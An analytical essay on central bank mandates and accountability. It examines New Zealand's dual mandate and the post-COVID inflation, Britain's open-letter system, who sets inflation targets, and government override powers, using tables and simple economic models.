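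The Bank has an interest in believing that its mandate did not cause it to err, and its later account was less clear-cut. Dann (2025), in *Covid response*, quotes its chief economist, Paul Conway, as saying that raising rates faster might have reduced inflation sooner, but "could have conflicted with the MPC's mandate back then". Conway also said that the data available at the time would have made this difficult. Both accounts can be true. With hindsight, employment was too high in 2021, so the inflation and employment goals both called for higher rates. The committee did not know this at the time, and its duty to support employment may have made it more cautious about raising them.

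An independent review of the Bank's COVID-19 response came out in September 2026, written by Athanasios Orphanides, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former governor of Cyprus's central bank, and David Archer, a former assistant governor in New Zealand. They thought the Bank responded well at first but kept the stimulus going too long, which led to what the finance minister called a costly boom and bust, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand review says COVID stimulus lasts too long* (2026). Policy took "a full year" to adjust to the recovery, as quoted in interest.co.nz's *'The stimulus was too strong for too long'*. The reviewers also criticised the dual mandate for giving the committee more discretion and guiding it to focus less on price stability. Farrar (2026), in *What the Reserve Bank got wrong and right with the Covid-19 response*, concluded from this that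 the change in the law had contributed to the inflation.

In *Once over fairly lightly*, a post on his blog Croaking Cassandra, Michael Reddell objects that the reviewers gave no analysis to support the point. They did not mention that the governor at the time had repeatedly said the second goal made no difference, or compare New Zealand with countries that had kept a single goal. Reddell's own argument relies on the Bank's forecasts. Through 2020 and the first half of 2021, these mostly showed inflation too low and unemployment too high, so a bank with either mandate would have wanted more stimulus. The forecasts were badly wrong, which Reddell blames on the committee, but a narrower mandate would not have corrected them.

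Reddell is a critic of the Bank, which makes his defence of it on this point more persuasive. His argument fits the period up to mid-2021 better than the months afterwards, when inflation was already above target and the committee had to decide how fast to move. Conway's remark suggests that the employment goal may have slowed the committee then, though nobody has shown by how much.

### Did the law change what people expected?

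The government had another reason for removing the goal, which doesn't depend on any past mistake by the committee. If businesses think a bank with two goals will tolerate inflation, they will raise prices and wages in advance, and inflation will be harder to control even if the bank intends to behave as before. The Treasury warned of this risk when the goal was introduced, and in 2023 it thought the goal's effect on perceptions might matter more than its effect on decisions.

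There is little sign in the figures that the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's mandate affected inflation expectations. RNZ's *Reserve Bank could have responded quicker to tackle Covid inflation* (2025) reported that the Bank's 2025 review found its actions had kept expectations anchored, even though it took them under the dual mandate. Firms still expected high inflation in the May 2025 survey that Hartwich and colleagues cite, almost a year and a half after Parliament removed the employment goal. In a different survey, of business leaders and forecasters, average expected inflation two years ahead was 2.36 percent in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *RBNZ Survey* (2026). That is reassuring, but hard to attribute to the change in the law, because respondents know the government's target as well as the Bank's goals.

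Results under the single goal have been mixed. Inflation was 4.1 percent in the year to June 2026 and 3.7 percent in the year to September, and the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Economy* (2026) put the likely figure for December at 4.4 percent, mostly because of fuel prices. Unemployment was 5.7 percent by September. The committee still voted 4 to 3 in October to keep its rate at 2.75 percent. It said it was discounting temporary disturbances to inflation and "avoiding unnecessary economic instability", but warned that rates would probably have to rise.

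A committee with two goals could have published the same statement. The split vote also fits poorly with the view that a second goal divides committees, a view Garriga and Rodriguez support with research on dissent at the Fed. New Zealand's committee recorded no dissent during the pandemic, when it had two goals, and divided almost evenly when it had one. The members disagreed in October about timing and how much weight to give different risks. In BusinessDesk's *Reserve Bank dual mandate not expected to move interest rate dial*, economists predicted that Labour's plan to restore the employment goal would not make much difference either.

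### Six countries from 2021 to 2023

As a start on the comparison Reddell wanted from the reviewers, the table lists six central banks in the order they first raised rates after the pandemic.

| | Objectives in law at the time | First rate rise | Peak inflation (percent, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Price stability and employment | October 2021 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | Price stability, then the government's economic policy | December 2021 | 11 |
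| United States | Employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates | March 2022 | 9 |
| Sweden | Price stability | April 2022 | 10 (without the effect of mortgage rates) |
| Australia | Stable currency, full employment and prosperity | May 2022 | 8 |
| Euro area | Price stability, then EU economic policies | July 2022 | 11 |

Inflation peaked at 7 to 9 percent in the three countries whose laws did not rank price stability above employment, and at 10 or 11 percent in the other three. The first bank to raise interest rates had an employment goal, and the last ranked price stability first. This does not show that employment goals reduce inflation, because Europe also lost much of its Russian gas in 2022. Reddell points out that gas prices mattered enormously there and not at all in New Zealand.

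The comparison is evidence against the claim that dual mandates were a main cause of the inflation, since banks with every kind of mandate made much the same forecasting mistake. But it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Energy prices hid the part of inflation that came from too much spending at home, which is the part a central bank can control. New Zealand looks worse on that measure because, according to Reddell, its economy was probably running further above its sustainable level than any other advanced economy's. Separating the two parts in each country would take a much more careful study than a table of peak inflation rates, and six countries would still be a small sample.

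### What a stricter bank would have done

Simulations avoid the problem of finding comparable countries, because an economist can rerun the same country's history with a different central bank. In the best-known recent example, from a Bank of England speech, Alan Taylor simulated Britain with a rate-setter who foresees everything and cares only about inflation. This rate-setter raises Bank Rate above 10 percent and still has it at about 7 percent in early 2026. In the simulation, the economy never fully recovers, and inflation is below target more often than not.

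Taylor ran the exercise again from the spring of 2024, when inflation was close to target but about to rise for a while. The stricter rate-setter keeps Bank Rate one percentage point higher than it was in March 2026, and unemployment is also much higher. Inflation returns to target about three months sooner, then stays below it for a long time.

These results put a rough upper limit on how much inflation Britain could have avoided by ignoring jobs. The stricter policy would have cut as much as 4 points from the actual inflation peak of about 11 percent and left households with permanently lower prices. Taylor, who favours lower rates, gives this benefit less attention than the recession needed to achieve it. His imaginary rate-setter is also more extreme than any real one. He sets λ at zero for illustration, which is not how the Bank's staff normally use the model.

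New Zealand's Reserve Bank published a similar exercise in 2025. In it, the Bank starts raising rates in February 2021 and tries to keep inflation at or below 3 percent, which does huge economic damage. Reddell thinks the exercise is too demanding, because inflation passed 3 percent only a few months after that date and no central bank can act so quickly. He would rather know what would have happened if the Bank had eased less in 2020.

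A bank with either mandate would have faced that question about the forecast. Neither simulation shows what a narrow mandate requires in practice. New Zealand's committee has price stability as its only economic goal, but in October 2026 a majority of its members chose to wait.

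## Does a numerical target make a central bank easier to hold to account?

The wording of a mandate may have little effect on inflation, but defenders of a narrow one also argue that it makes a central bank easier to judge, because anyone can see whether the bank has met a single numerical goal. Accountability requires a standard, an explanation and a consequence. In New Zealand and Britain, which have the most formal systems, the target has provided a standard and the banks have usually explained their misses, but no governor has lost the job over one.

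### New Zealand's two breaches

New Zealand's 1989 Act let the finance minister have the governor dismissed for inadequate performance against the inflation target. *Part IV. New Zealand* (1997), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes what happened when inflation first went over the limit. Output was growing by 5 to 6 percent a year in 1993 and 1994, and the Reserve Bank did not know how much growth the economy could sustain after a decade of reforms. The Bank began to tighten monetary policy only in 1994. Private forecasters soon predicted that inflation would leave the 0 to 2 percent range, and reporters asked the finance minister, William Birch, whether he would dismiss the governor, Don Brash, if it did. Birch replied that the Bank's forecasts gave no reason to expect a breach.

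In May 1995 the Bank changed its forecast. Underlying inflation, the adjusted measure used to judge the Bank, peaked at 2.2 percent in the second quarter, and the government immediately asked the Bank to explain the extra 0.2 points. Brash took "full responsibility" for not acting sooner but called the breach temporary. He said he would not resign, and Birch backed him.

Inflation rose above 2 percent again in early 1996. On 19 April the Bank's board wrote to Birch recommending that Brash stay, mainly because the trend in underlying inflation was under control. Hardly anyone thought monetary policy was too loose, and the public was complaining about interest rates above 9 percent and a strong currency that hurt exporters. Shortly before the board wrote, Brash had defended the target to an Auckland business audience in *Economic policy issues facing the nation*, although the Bank expected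 unemployment to rise from 6.1 to 6.9 percent. Under a strict reading of his agreement, Brash could have been dismissed for tolerating inflation while his critics accused him of fighting it too hard.

Underlying inflation was 2.3 percent in the figures published that October. In December a new coalition government kept Brash as governor and widened the range to 0 to 3 percent, which brought inflation back inside it. That was probably the right decision, and because the target was published, the board and the minister at least had to take a position on a miss of a few tenths of a point.

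### Who worked out the figure

Statistics New Zealand compiled the consumer price index, but the Reserve Bank made some of the adjustments that turned it into underlying inflation. The Bank left out the effect of interest rates on mortgage and credit costs, using a Statistics New Zealand series to do so. It also left out tax changes and government charges that moved prices by at least 0.25 percent in a year, oil prices in 1990–91 and 1994, and timber prices in 1993–94. The Bank had said in 1991 that it could not fully specify such shocks in advance, so it made some of these exclusions by judgement.

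In the second quarter of 1995, unadjusted inflation was 4.6 percent, more than twice the underlying rate. Much of the gap came from mortgage costs, which rise with the Bank's own interest rate, so it was reasonable to leave them out. But the New York study argues that letting a bank define the measure used to judge it undermines the arrangement's impartiality.

The Bank does not seem to have abused this power. It reported both breaches on its own measure, although excluding another 0.25 points would have lowered the first from 2.2 percent to 1.95 and hidden it. Outsiders still had to trust the Bank. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) produces the index and the Bank of England has no say in what to leave out, so anyone can check the figure. But the governor then has to explain increases that the Bank of England could not have prevented.

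### Britain's open letters

When inflation is more than a point above or below target, the Bank of England publishes the governor's open letter with the minutes of the next Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) meeting, and the Chancellor replies. The governor has to write again if inflation is still that far off three months later. According to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters*, the governor should cover:

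- the outlook for inflation and why it has left the target
- what the MPC is doing about it
- how long the MPC thinks the return to target should take
- the trade-off that it has made between inflation and output
- how this meets the government's objectives

In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean, who later joined the Bank of England, estimated that inflation would be far enough off target to require a letter perhaps 40 to 60 percent of the time. The first letter took ten years to come, as the Bank reminded MPs in its December 2026 evidence, according to Financial News. Governors have written about forty letters since. If each covers about three months, inflation has been outside the band for roughly a third of the time since 1997, so Bean's estimate was too high but not absurd. Letters have recently become routine. Bailey (2025) explained inflation of 3.8 percent in September, then wrote again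 in December about a rate of 3.2 percent.

The exchange of April 2026 shows what the public gets from the system. On 22 April the ONS reported that inflation had risen to 3.3 percent in March. February's rate of 3.0 percent was exactly a point above target, so no letter had been due. On 30 April Bailey (2026) wrote to Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, explaining that war in the Middle East had restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and pushed up the price of oil. Since February, petrol had risen from 130 to about 157 pence a litre, and diesel from 141 to 190.

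Energy directly contributed 0.3 points to March's inflation rate of 3.3 percent. Bailey also blamed services prices, which had risen by 4.5 percent in a year. The war pushed inflation over the trigger, but most of the gap between 3.3 percent and the target had other causes. A careful reader could work this out from the letter, which counts in the system's favour.

Bailey was much less precise about the MPC's own choices. He wrote that inflation would return to 2 percent "sustainably in the medium term" and listed the factors that affect how long this should take, but he gave no date. He wrote that the MPC sets policy in a way that helps to sustain growth and employment, but he did not say how much extra inflation it was accepting to support them. The MPC had kept Bank Rate at 3.75 percent, even though its staff now expected inflation in the third quarter to be 1.4 points higher than they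 had forecast in February.

Reeves replied the same day in HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026). She wrote that the government fully supported the MPC's independence and that the MPC was responsible for returning inflation to target. Most of the letter is about the government's own measures. She did not ask when inflation would return to 2 percent or comment on the decision to hold Bank Rate, and she ended by thanking Bailey and the MPC for their work.

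Reeves also pointed out that the government had frozen rail fares and prescription charges and taken £150 off energy bills, measures that forecasters expected to lower inflation by 0.4 points that year. March inflation was only 0.3 points above the trigger, so a Chancellor's budget can determine whether a governor has to write a letter.

John Healey, her successor, received a letter on 17 September about inflation of 3.1 percent and also replied the same day, according to Financial News. More letters will probably follow, since the Bank expects inflation to rise further.

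No letter has led to a governor's removal. The closest thing to a consequence has been Ben Bernanke's review of the Bank's forecasting, which the Bank's own governing body commissioned after the inflation of 2021 to 2023. The Bank accepted all twelve of his recommendations and published its first report evaluating its forecasts in January 2026. But the review followed years of large misses and public criticism, and might well have happened without the letters.

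Members of the MPC also report to the Treasury Committee, individually as well as together. MPs can use the individual reports to compare members' reasoning, which a single letter from the governor does not allow. Bailey (2026), in *Report to the Treasury Committee*, described a balance between the risk of stubborn inflation and the risk of a weak economy. Taylor (2026), in *Report to the Treasury Select Committee*, wrote in his account of the year that wage growth had been nearing the right rate before the war.

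### Two goals, one number

The Federal Reserve has a 2 percent inflation target but no numerical target for employment. Under the British rule, its chair would have had to write a letter explaining the miss in August 2026, when inflation was 3.7 percent. American law requires no such letter. The chair testifies to Congress twice a year whether or not the Fed is meeting its goals.

| | New Zealand, 1995 | United Kingdom, 2026 | United States, 2026 |
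|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 to 2 percent, agreed by the minister and the governor | 2 percent, set by the Chancellor | 2 percent, set by the Fed, and no number for jobs |
| Explanation after a miss | The governor answers to the board and the minister | Open letter and reply | Nothing beyond regular testimony and press conferences |
| Consequence after a miss | The minister may seek the governor's dismissal | None specified | None specified |

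A numerical target for only one of a central bank's two goals makes the bank easier to judge on that goal, and may lead people to judge it on little else. The Fed has a numerical target for inflation but not for employment. In August 2026, Kevin Warsh accepted an unemployment rate of 4.1 percent as full employment. If the lowest sustainable rate were really 3.5 percent, about a million more Americans could have had jobs, and no outsider could have proved that the Fed had fallen short.

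In the United States, the main consequence a Federal Reserve chair faces for their performance comes when their four-year term ends and the president decides whether to renominate them. Even with an inflation target, the president can use that decision to punish the chair either for high inflation or for keeping interest rates high enough to bring it down.

### Why a miss is not proof of a mistake

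Interest rates affect inflation slowly, so the decisions that influenced British inflation in March 2026 were mostly made in 2024 and early 2025, by people who did not know there would be a war.

Suppose that good governors miss their inflation target by more than a percentage point in a third of all years, and poor governors in half of them. If there are equal numbers of each, and the government dismisses every governor who misses in the first year, 40 percent of those it dismisses will be good. If it dismisses only those who miss in at least three years out of four, about a quarter of them will still be good, and it will catch fewer than a third of the poor ones. Monthly figures help less than one might expect, because each month's annual inflation rate shares eleven of its twelve months with the previous one.

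A reviewer can do better by looking at the decision itself. If inflation is 5 percent against a target of 2, the reviewer can go back two years and ask what the bank expected when it set the rate. If its own forecast showed inflation at 3.5 percent and it left the rate unchanged, it either made a poor decision or chose to put jobs first without saying so. If it expected 2 percent, the reviewer can ask whether that was sensible given the data it had, and whether outside forecasters agreed. The bank should have to explain a forecast well below everyone else's, but it was unlucky if it missed the target because of an oil shock that no one foresaw.

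However, if most forecasters make the same mistake, as they did in 2021, a central bank that also makes it will look no worse by comparison.

### Svensson's review of New Zealand

The best example of such a review is Lars Svensson's in New Zealand. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's formal reply, *Reserve Bank Submission On Monetary Policy Review* (2001), quotes his verdicts on three episodes. Comparing those verdicts with the inflation record makes it harder to argue that a central bank can be judged only by whether it meets its target.

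| Period | Inflation on the target measure | Svensson's verdict on policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–93 | Within the range | Slow to tighten, but the mistake was "not unreasonable" |
| 1995–96 | Above the range twice | Appropriate or somewhat too tight |
| Mid-1997 to March 1999 | Within the wider range | A "substantial deviation" from best practice |

The breaches of 1995 and 1996 followed the Bank's slow response in 1992 and 1993, when inflation had looked fine. By the time inflation breached the target, the Bank was already correcting its mistake, perhaps too firmly. A minister who dismissed Brash in 1995 would have been punishing him for a mistake made about two years earlier that an expert later found understandable.

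Svensson thought the Reserve Bank of New Zealand made its worst mistake while inflation was on target. From mid-1997 the Bank steered by a monetary conditions index, which combined interest rates and the exchange rate in one figure. A weaker currency counted as looser policy, so on the Bank's usual weights, interest rates had to rise by one percentage point to offset a 2 percent fall in the New Zealand dollar. When the Asian financial crisis hurt exports and weakened the currency, steering by the index pushed interest rates up just as the economy needed lower ones. The Bank admitted that using the index had been inappropriate, and by 2001 it had not used one for two years.

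Svensson judged each decision by the circumstances at the time and by the best practice of other central banks, writing that "perfection is an inappropriate bench-mark". His review is therefore a fairer test than the target, but it depends more on judgement. He was a leading academic supporter of inflation targeting, so he was unlikely to conclude that the whole approach was wrong. His harshest finding also agreed with what the Bank itself had told him.

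Svensson also wanted stronger oversight of the governor. The governor chaired the board that was supposed to monitor him, although the Bank had handed the monitoring to a committee of outside directors. Svensson recommended that the board consist only of outsiders, choose its own chair and publish a yearly evaluation of monetary policy. He also proposed a yearly conference of experts, and expert help for the parliamentary committee that questioned the governor. The Bank agreed that the governor should not be chair and liked the published evaluation, but it wanted the governor and deputies to stay on the board and thought a conference every second year would be enough. Most of these proposals would have improved the explanation of policy, but none tightened the link between a missed target and dismissal.

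### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. The common version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The British government encountered this problem in the early 1980s, when it tried to control inflation by limiting the growth of the money supply. Money grew much faster than planned, partly because ministers had lifted controls on banks, yet inflation fell.

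If Goodhart's law applies to inflation targets too, a central bank could hit its target without achieving stable prices. The Reserve Bank's power over its own inflation measure created that risk, and a government's power to freeze rail fares also creates it.

The reply is that low inflation is much closer to what the public wants than steady money growth is. Households benefit directly when prices rise slowly, but hardly anyone cares how fast bank deposits grow. Having a separate agency calculate the price index guards against the most obvious way of cheating, which is to manipulate the index.

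A stronger version of the objection is that when a central bank sets rates well, its remaining misses come mostly from shocks it didn't foresee. Suppose that shocks typically move inflation by 1 point, that a poor bank's own errors typically move it by 2, and that a good bank's move it by 0.5. If shocks and errors are unrelated, errors cause 80 percent of the variance of inflation at the poor bank and only 20 percent at the good one. A target can therefore help overseers detect very bad policy, such as New Zealand's in the 1970s, but it does little to distinguish a good governor from a fairly good one.

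### What the number leaves out

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) raises a different problem. When an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, paying for those tasks makes the worker neglect the others. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend less time on anything the tests leave out.

Suppose a governor has 10 units of attention to divide between inflation, which outsiders can measure, and the health of the financial system, which they mostly can't. The value to the public is the sum of the square roots of the attention given to each task, so the first units spent on either one matter most. The governor cares about both tasks equally until the government adds a reward for good inflation results.

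| Weight the governor gives to inflation | Attention to inflation | Attention to the financial system | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as to the financial system | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Twice as much | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Three times as much | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |

The reward makes the public worse off because it redirects the governor's attention without increasing it. If doubling the weight also made the governor work harder, raising the total to 12 units, the value would be 4.65 and the reward would be worthwhile. The theory that a single clear mission makes officials work harder relies on this kind of gain, which is probably small for rate-setters.

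New Zealand's experience in the mid-1990s offers some support for Holmström and Milgrom. The New York study found that trying to keep inflation inside a narrow band every quarter caused wider swings in interest rates and the exchange rate than might have been desirable. In October 1995 Brash said he would rather aim at the centre of the range, because forecasts could not be precise enough to keep inflation safely inside it at 1.8 or 1.9 percent. By the time of Svensson's review, the agreement also required the Bank to avoid "unnecessary instability in output, interest rates and the exchange rate", a goal that had no numerical target.

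Holmström and Milgrom's remedy was to give easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure tasks to another. Britain has done something similar by giving interest rates to the Monetary Policy Committee and financial stability to the Financial Policy Committee. The separation is incomplete, since the governor chairs both, but the members who answer for the inflation figure are not the only ones responsible for financial stability, which is hard to measure. A longer deadline also helps, because a bank that has to return inflation to target over the medium term has less reason to sacrifice its other goals to the next quarterly figure.

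### Explanation without a penalty

Many critics of the Bank of England think it should have to do more than explain its failures. In *The Bank of England writes another letter*, John Redwood, a former Conservative minister, mocks the arrangement under which the Bank, when it fails, has to write to the Chancellor, who is then "empowered to write back". City AM's *It’s time to revisit Bank of England independence* proposes amending the 1998 Act to set explicit consequences for "significant or prolonged deviations" from the Bank's objectives, possibly including removing the governor or other MPC members.

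There is a good democratic argument behind this. Voters can remove a minister who lets inflation reach 11 percent, but they cannot remove the governor, and the people who can have never done so over inflation. An official who faces no consequences may come to treat the letter as paperwork, and the letters of April 2026 read a little like paperwork.

An automatic penalty would be worse, though. A law requiring dismissal whenever inflation was more than a point off target would have removed all three governors who have held office since 2007. Mark Carney's letters were mostly about inflation that was too low. The threat would also give a governor reason to raise rates sharply after an energy shock, however many jobs were lost, to get inflation back inside the band before the next figure. The words "significant or prolonged" avoid some of this, but someone then has to decide what counts and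 whether the Bank was at fault.

The Chancellor is not well placed to hold the Bank of England to account. Redwood points out that the Bank needed the Treasury's approval for its bond purchases, so a Chancellor who criticises the results may be criticising a joint decision. Governments also gain when unexpected inflation reduces the real value of their debts, as Barro and Gordon showed.

Parliament has fewer conflicts of interest. In a May 2024 debate, the chair of the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee said that "a democratic deficit has emerged" (Parallel Parliament, *Bank of England (Economic Affairs Committee Report) Debate*, 2024). The committee wanted Parliament to review the Bank's remit and operations every five years. *High time to reassess the Bank of England's independence* (2025), from the central banking think tank OMFIF, calls for a full public inquiry into the inflation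 of 2021 to 2023 because Bernanke's review was largely technical.

Regular reviews would meet most of the democratic objection if neither the Bank nor the Treasury chose the reviewers. Reviewers could take account of wars and forecasting errors, and MPs could use their findings when questioning a governor or a candidate for the MPC. The Treasury Committee has asked in its current inquiry whether the right mechanisms exist to hold the Bank to account, including over appointments. The Bank replied in its December evidence that the framework is ultimately up to ministers and Parliament.

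## Who sets the target and who may suspend it

A numerical target constrains a central bank more if somebody else picks the number, because a bank that sets its own target can choose one it expects to hit. Who picks the number has little to do with how many goals the law lists. The European Central Bank and the Bank of England both have ranked goals, but the ECB chose its own 2 percent target and a minister chose the Bank of England's.

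### Four ways to choose the number

| Who chooses | Where | How the number changes | Did the bank write its own standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister | United Kingdom; New Zealand since 2019 | A new remit | No, though it may advise |
| The minister and the bank together | New Zealand from 1990 to 2018; Canada | A new agreement | Partly |
| The bank | United States; euro area | The bank's own announcement | Yes |
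| The legislature | No major central bank today | A new law | No |

The claim that a central bank answers to someone else's standard is strongest when the minister sets the target. New Zealand's 2021 Act lets the minister issue a remit at any time after consulting the Reserve Bank, but the remit must not be inconsistent with price stability. The Bank still has some influence, because at least every five years it must seek public views and give the minister advice, which it must later publish. In a 2018 post on Croaking Cassandra, Michael Reddell welcomed the plan to let ministers decide alone because it made elected politicians responsible for the goal. It also ended the awkward practice of asking incoming governors to agree technical targets before their appointment, often with little help from staff.

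The weakness of this arrangement is that it gives control of the target to ministers, the people whom independence was meant to restrain. A minister who wants a boom before an election can raise the target, and the main protection is that everyone will see the change.

An agreement between the government and the central bank protects the inflation target better. Under New Zealand's 1989 Act, the minister had the advantage before appointing a governor, but afterwards could change the targets only with the governor's consent. Canada's government and central bank renew their agreement every five years, so a government cannot easily reopen the target just because it dislikes a particular interest rate. The latest renewal came a week after the Bank of Canada raised its rate for the first time in three years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal*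 (2026). The target stays at 2 percent, the middle of a 1 to 3 percent range, until December 2031.

Setting the target by agreement makes it less clear who is responsible. The governor, Tiff Macklem, had ruled out changing the target well before the renewal, according to Baystreet.ca's *Bank Of Canada Will Not Review 2% Inflation Target*, so the bank clearly did much of the choosing. In the previous agreement (Bank of Canada, 2021), the government and the bank accepted "joint responsibility" for achieving the target. This makes it hard for the finance minister to judge a miss, because the minister shares responsibility for it.

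A central bank that sets its own inflation target can also change what counts as success. In 1998 the ECB defined price stability as inflation below 2 percent. In 2003 it said it would aim for a rate below but close to 2 percent, and in 2021 it adopted a 2 percent target that treats inflation above or below it as equally undesirable. Euro area inflation averaged about 1 percent from 2013 to 2019, which met the 1998 definition but would have clearly missed the 2021 target. The ECB had good reasons for each change, and the latest made its target harder to meet, but no elected body had to approve any of them.

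Legislators could make the target hard to manipulate by writing the number into law, but it would also be hard to correct, because any change would need new legislation. The American goals for 1983 came close, but Congress set them for the country and not specifically for the Fed. Legislators have more often fixed an exchange rate. In 1991 Argentina's Congress tied the currency to the US dollar by law, which helped end very high inflation. When the economy later fell into a long slump, the central bank could not let the currency fall, and Argentina's Congress abandoned the link only in January 2002, during a debt default.

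How hard it is to change a central bank's goals depends on the country. On 30 November 2023, New Zealand's Treasury finished its advice on removing the central bank's employment goal, and the amended law was in force by 20 December. The United States has not changed the Federal Reserve's main goals since 1977.

The body that sets the inflation target may not be the one that decides between inflation and jobs when they conflict. The British remit leaves that decision to the Monetary Policy Committee. Under the 2021 Canadian agreement, low inflation was the primary objective, and the bank was to use the target range to seek high employment "when conditions warrant", which the bank would judge. New Zealand came closest to having a minister decide. In 2023, when its central bank still had two goals, the Treasury and the Reserve Bank both advised the minister to put price stability first in the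 remit, in effect asking a politician to rank the goals.

### New Zealand's moving range

Critics of New Zealand's agreed target suspected that ministers and governors would loosen it whenever the governor was about to miss it. The record is public, so anyone can check whether this happened.

| Date | Target for yearly inflation | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| March 1990 | 0 to 2 percent by the end of 1992 | First agreement under the 1989 Act |
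| Late 1990 | The same, by the end of 1993 | New government |
| December 1996 | 0 to 3 percent | New coalition, after two breaches |
| December 1997 | 0 to 3 percent, on an index without credit costs | Don Brash's next term |
| December 1999 | 0 to 3 percent, on the full consumer price index again | New government |
| September 2002 | 1 to 3 percent, on average over the medium term | New governor, Alan Bollard |
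| September 2012 | The same, with a focus on the 2 percent midpoint | New governor, Graeme Wheeler |
| March 2018 | The same, with a mention of employment | New governor, Adrian Orr |

Brash did not need the extra year he got in 1990, since inflation was under 2 percent by the end of 1991. The agreement changed price indexes in 1997 and 1999 to deal with the old problem that the Bank's own rate rises pushed up measured inflation. In 1999 Statistics New Zealand took interest rates out of the consumer price index, and the agreement went back to using it.

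The 1996 change, which put Brash back inside the range, looks most like a rescue, but his job was not in danger by then because the board and the finance minister had already backed him. A former Reserve Bank economist recalls in Scoop's *Is the Reserve Bank the cure or the disease?* (2011) that Winston Peters had called for Brash's dismissal when Parliament debated the breach. Peters then joined the coalition that widened the range.

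The old range was also probably too narrow for any governor to meet reliably. If unforeseeable shocks move yearly inflation by about 1 point either way in a typical year (a standard deviation of 1), a governor who always aims for the middle will miss a range of 0 to 2 percent in about a third of all years, and a range of 0 to 3 percent in about one year in eight. The 2011 review similarly concludes from the history that the strict target had "stacked" the odds against Brash. It puts average inflation under him, excluding his first two years, at 1.9 percent.

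The 2002 change made failure much harder to establish, though it did not rescue anyone, because Bollard had not yet started as governor. If the medium term means four years, and one year's shock is unrelated to the next, a governor who aims for 2 percent has only about a one-in-twenty chance of an average outside the 1 to 3 percent range. A governor who aims for 2.8 percent still has about a two-thirds chance of staying inside it. Under Bollard, inflation was above 3 percent in ten of the fourteen quarters from September 2005 to December 2008. It still averaged 2.8 percent, leaving out his first two years and the effect of a rise in the sales tax. The 2011 review counts that average as success against the target, although it harshly criticizes the boom and bust in house prices.

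The 2002 agreement, published by Scoop, required the Bank to explain why inflation had left the target range, or was likely to, and what it was doing about it. Reddell was uneasy that the 2018 agreement, which followed years of inflation below the midpoint, dropped both this requirement and the list of shocks that could excuse a miss.

Most of these changes therefore corrected a badly designed target. They also all moved in the same direction, raising the midpoint of the range from 1 percent to 1.5 in 1996 and to 2 in 2002. This fits Carl Walsh's warning that a government able to renegotiate will set the limit too high. At 1 percent inflation prices double in about 70 years, and at 2 percent in about 35. But the midpoint has since stayed at 2 percent, the figure most rich countries use, through five changes of governing party or coalition and one bout of inflation above 7 percent.

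### Suspending the objective in public

Some governments have an override, a legal power to publicly suspend or replace the central bank's objective without waiting for a new agreement or law. New Zealand put one in section 12 of the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* and kept a revised version in section 125 of the 2021 Act. Britain's is in section 19 of the Bank of England Act, in the UK Parliament's *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998).

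| | New Zealand, section 12 (1989) | New Zealand, section 125 (2021) | United Kingdom, section 19 (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None; the minister's advice is enough | None, but the minister must first consider changing the remit | The public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" must require it, in the Treasury's view, after consulting the governor |
| Effect | Another economic objective replaces price stability | Other objectives replace price stability or join it | The Treasury gives the Bank directions on monetary policy |
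| Publicity | The Gazette and Parliament | The Gazette and Parliament, which can cancel the order | Parliament; the order lapses unless both Houses approve it within 28 days |
| Time limit | 12 months, renewable | 12 months, renewable | Three months |

No government appears to have used any of these powers. The British one looks the hardest to use, but it goes further than New Zealand's. A New Zealand order changes the goal and leaves the central bank to decide how to reach it, whereas a British Chancellor could tell the Bank of England what interest rate to set.

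New Zealand's 1989 Act also kept ministers from bypassing the override. The minister could direct the Bank to buy or sell foreign currency, and could use this power to weaken the New Zealand dollar before an election, which would raise prices. The Bank could refuse a direction that the governor thought inconsistent with price stability, unless the government made a section 12 order. A minister who wanted to sacrifice price stability for a weaker currency therefore had to announce it. The 2021 Act kept a similar right of refusal.

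Canada adopted its own power to direct the central bank after a damaging dispute over tight money between the government and the bank's governor, James Coyne, who resigned in 1961. It had been unclear who had the final word. Since 1967 the finance minister has been able to issue a written, published directive, though none has done so. American and European law contain no such power. A president who disagrees with the Fed has to persuade Congress, appoint different people as terms end, or complain in public.

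### Why a costly override can help

Susanne Lohmann argued in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) that a government's power to override its central bank can be part of the best design, even though it seems to weaken the bank's independence, as long as the government loses something by using it. In her model, the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and keeps the right to overrule that person.

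The economy used earlier to explain Walsh's contracts illustrates this. Unemployment is normally 5 percent, the government would like it to be 3 percent, and the loss to society is half the square of inflation plus half the square of the gap between unemployment and 3 percent.

This simplified example assumes that the banker cares only about preventing inflation, so people expect none, and that an override harms the government by 5 on the same scale, through bad headlines and nervous investors.

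1. A shock adds 4 points to unemployment. If the bank keeps inflation at zero, unemployment is 9 percent and the cost is 18.
2. If the government overrides the bank, its best choice is 3 percent inflation, which brings unemployment down to 6 percent and the cost to 9. It gains 9 and pays 5 for the override, so it will act.
3. The banker can work this out too, and lets inflation rise to about 0.8 percent. The cost is now 14, and an override would gain the government only 5, which is no more than its price.
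4. The government leaves the bank alone.

| Shock to unemployment (points) | Government's gain from overriding a bank that holds inflation at zero | Inflation the bank chooses | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 16 | 1.8 | 9.2 |

The bank ignores the government in ordinary years and bends in very bad ones. If the override were free, the government would use it every year, people would expect that, and the economy would be back at 2 percent inflation with no extra jobs. If there were no override, the largest shock would leave unemployment at 11 percent. (The table assumes that large shocks are rare enough for people to go on expecting zero inflation.)

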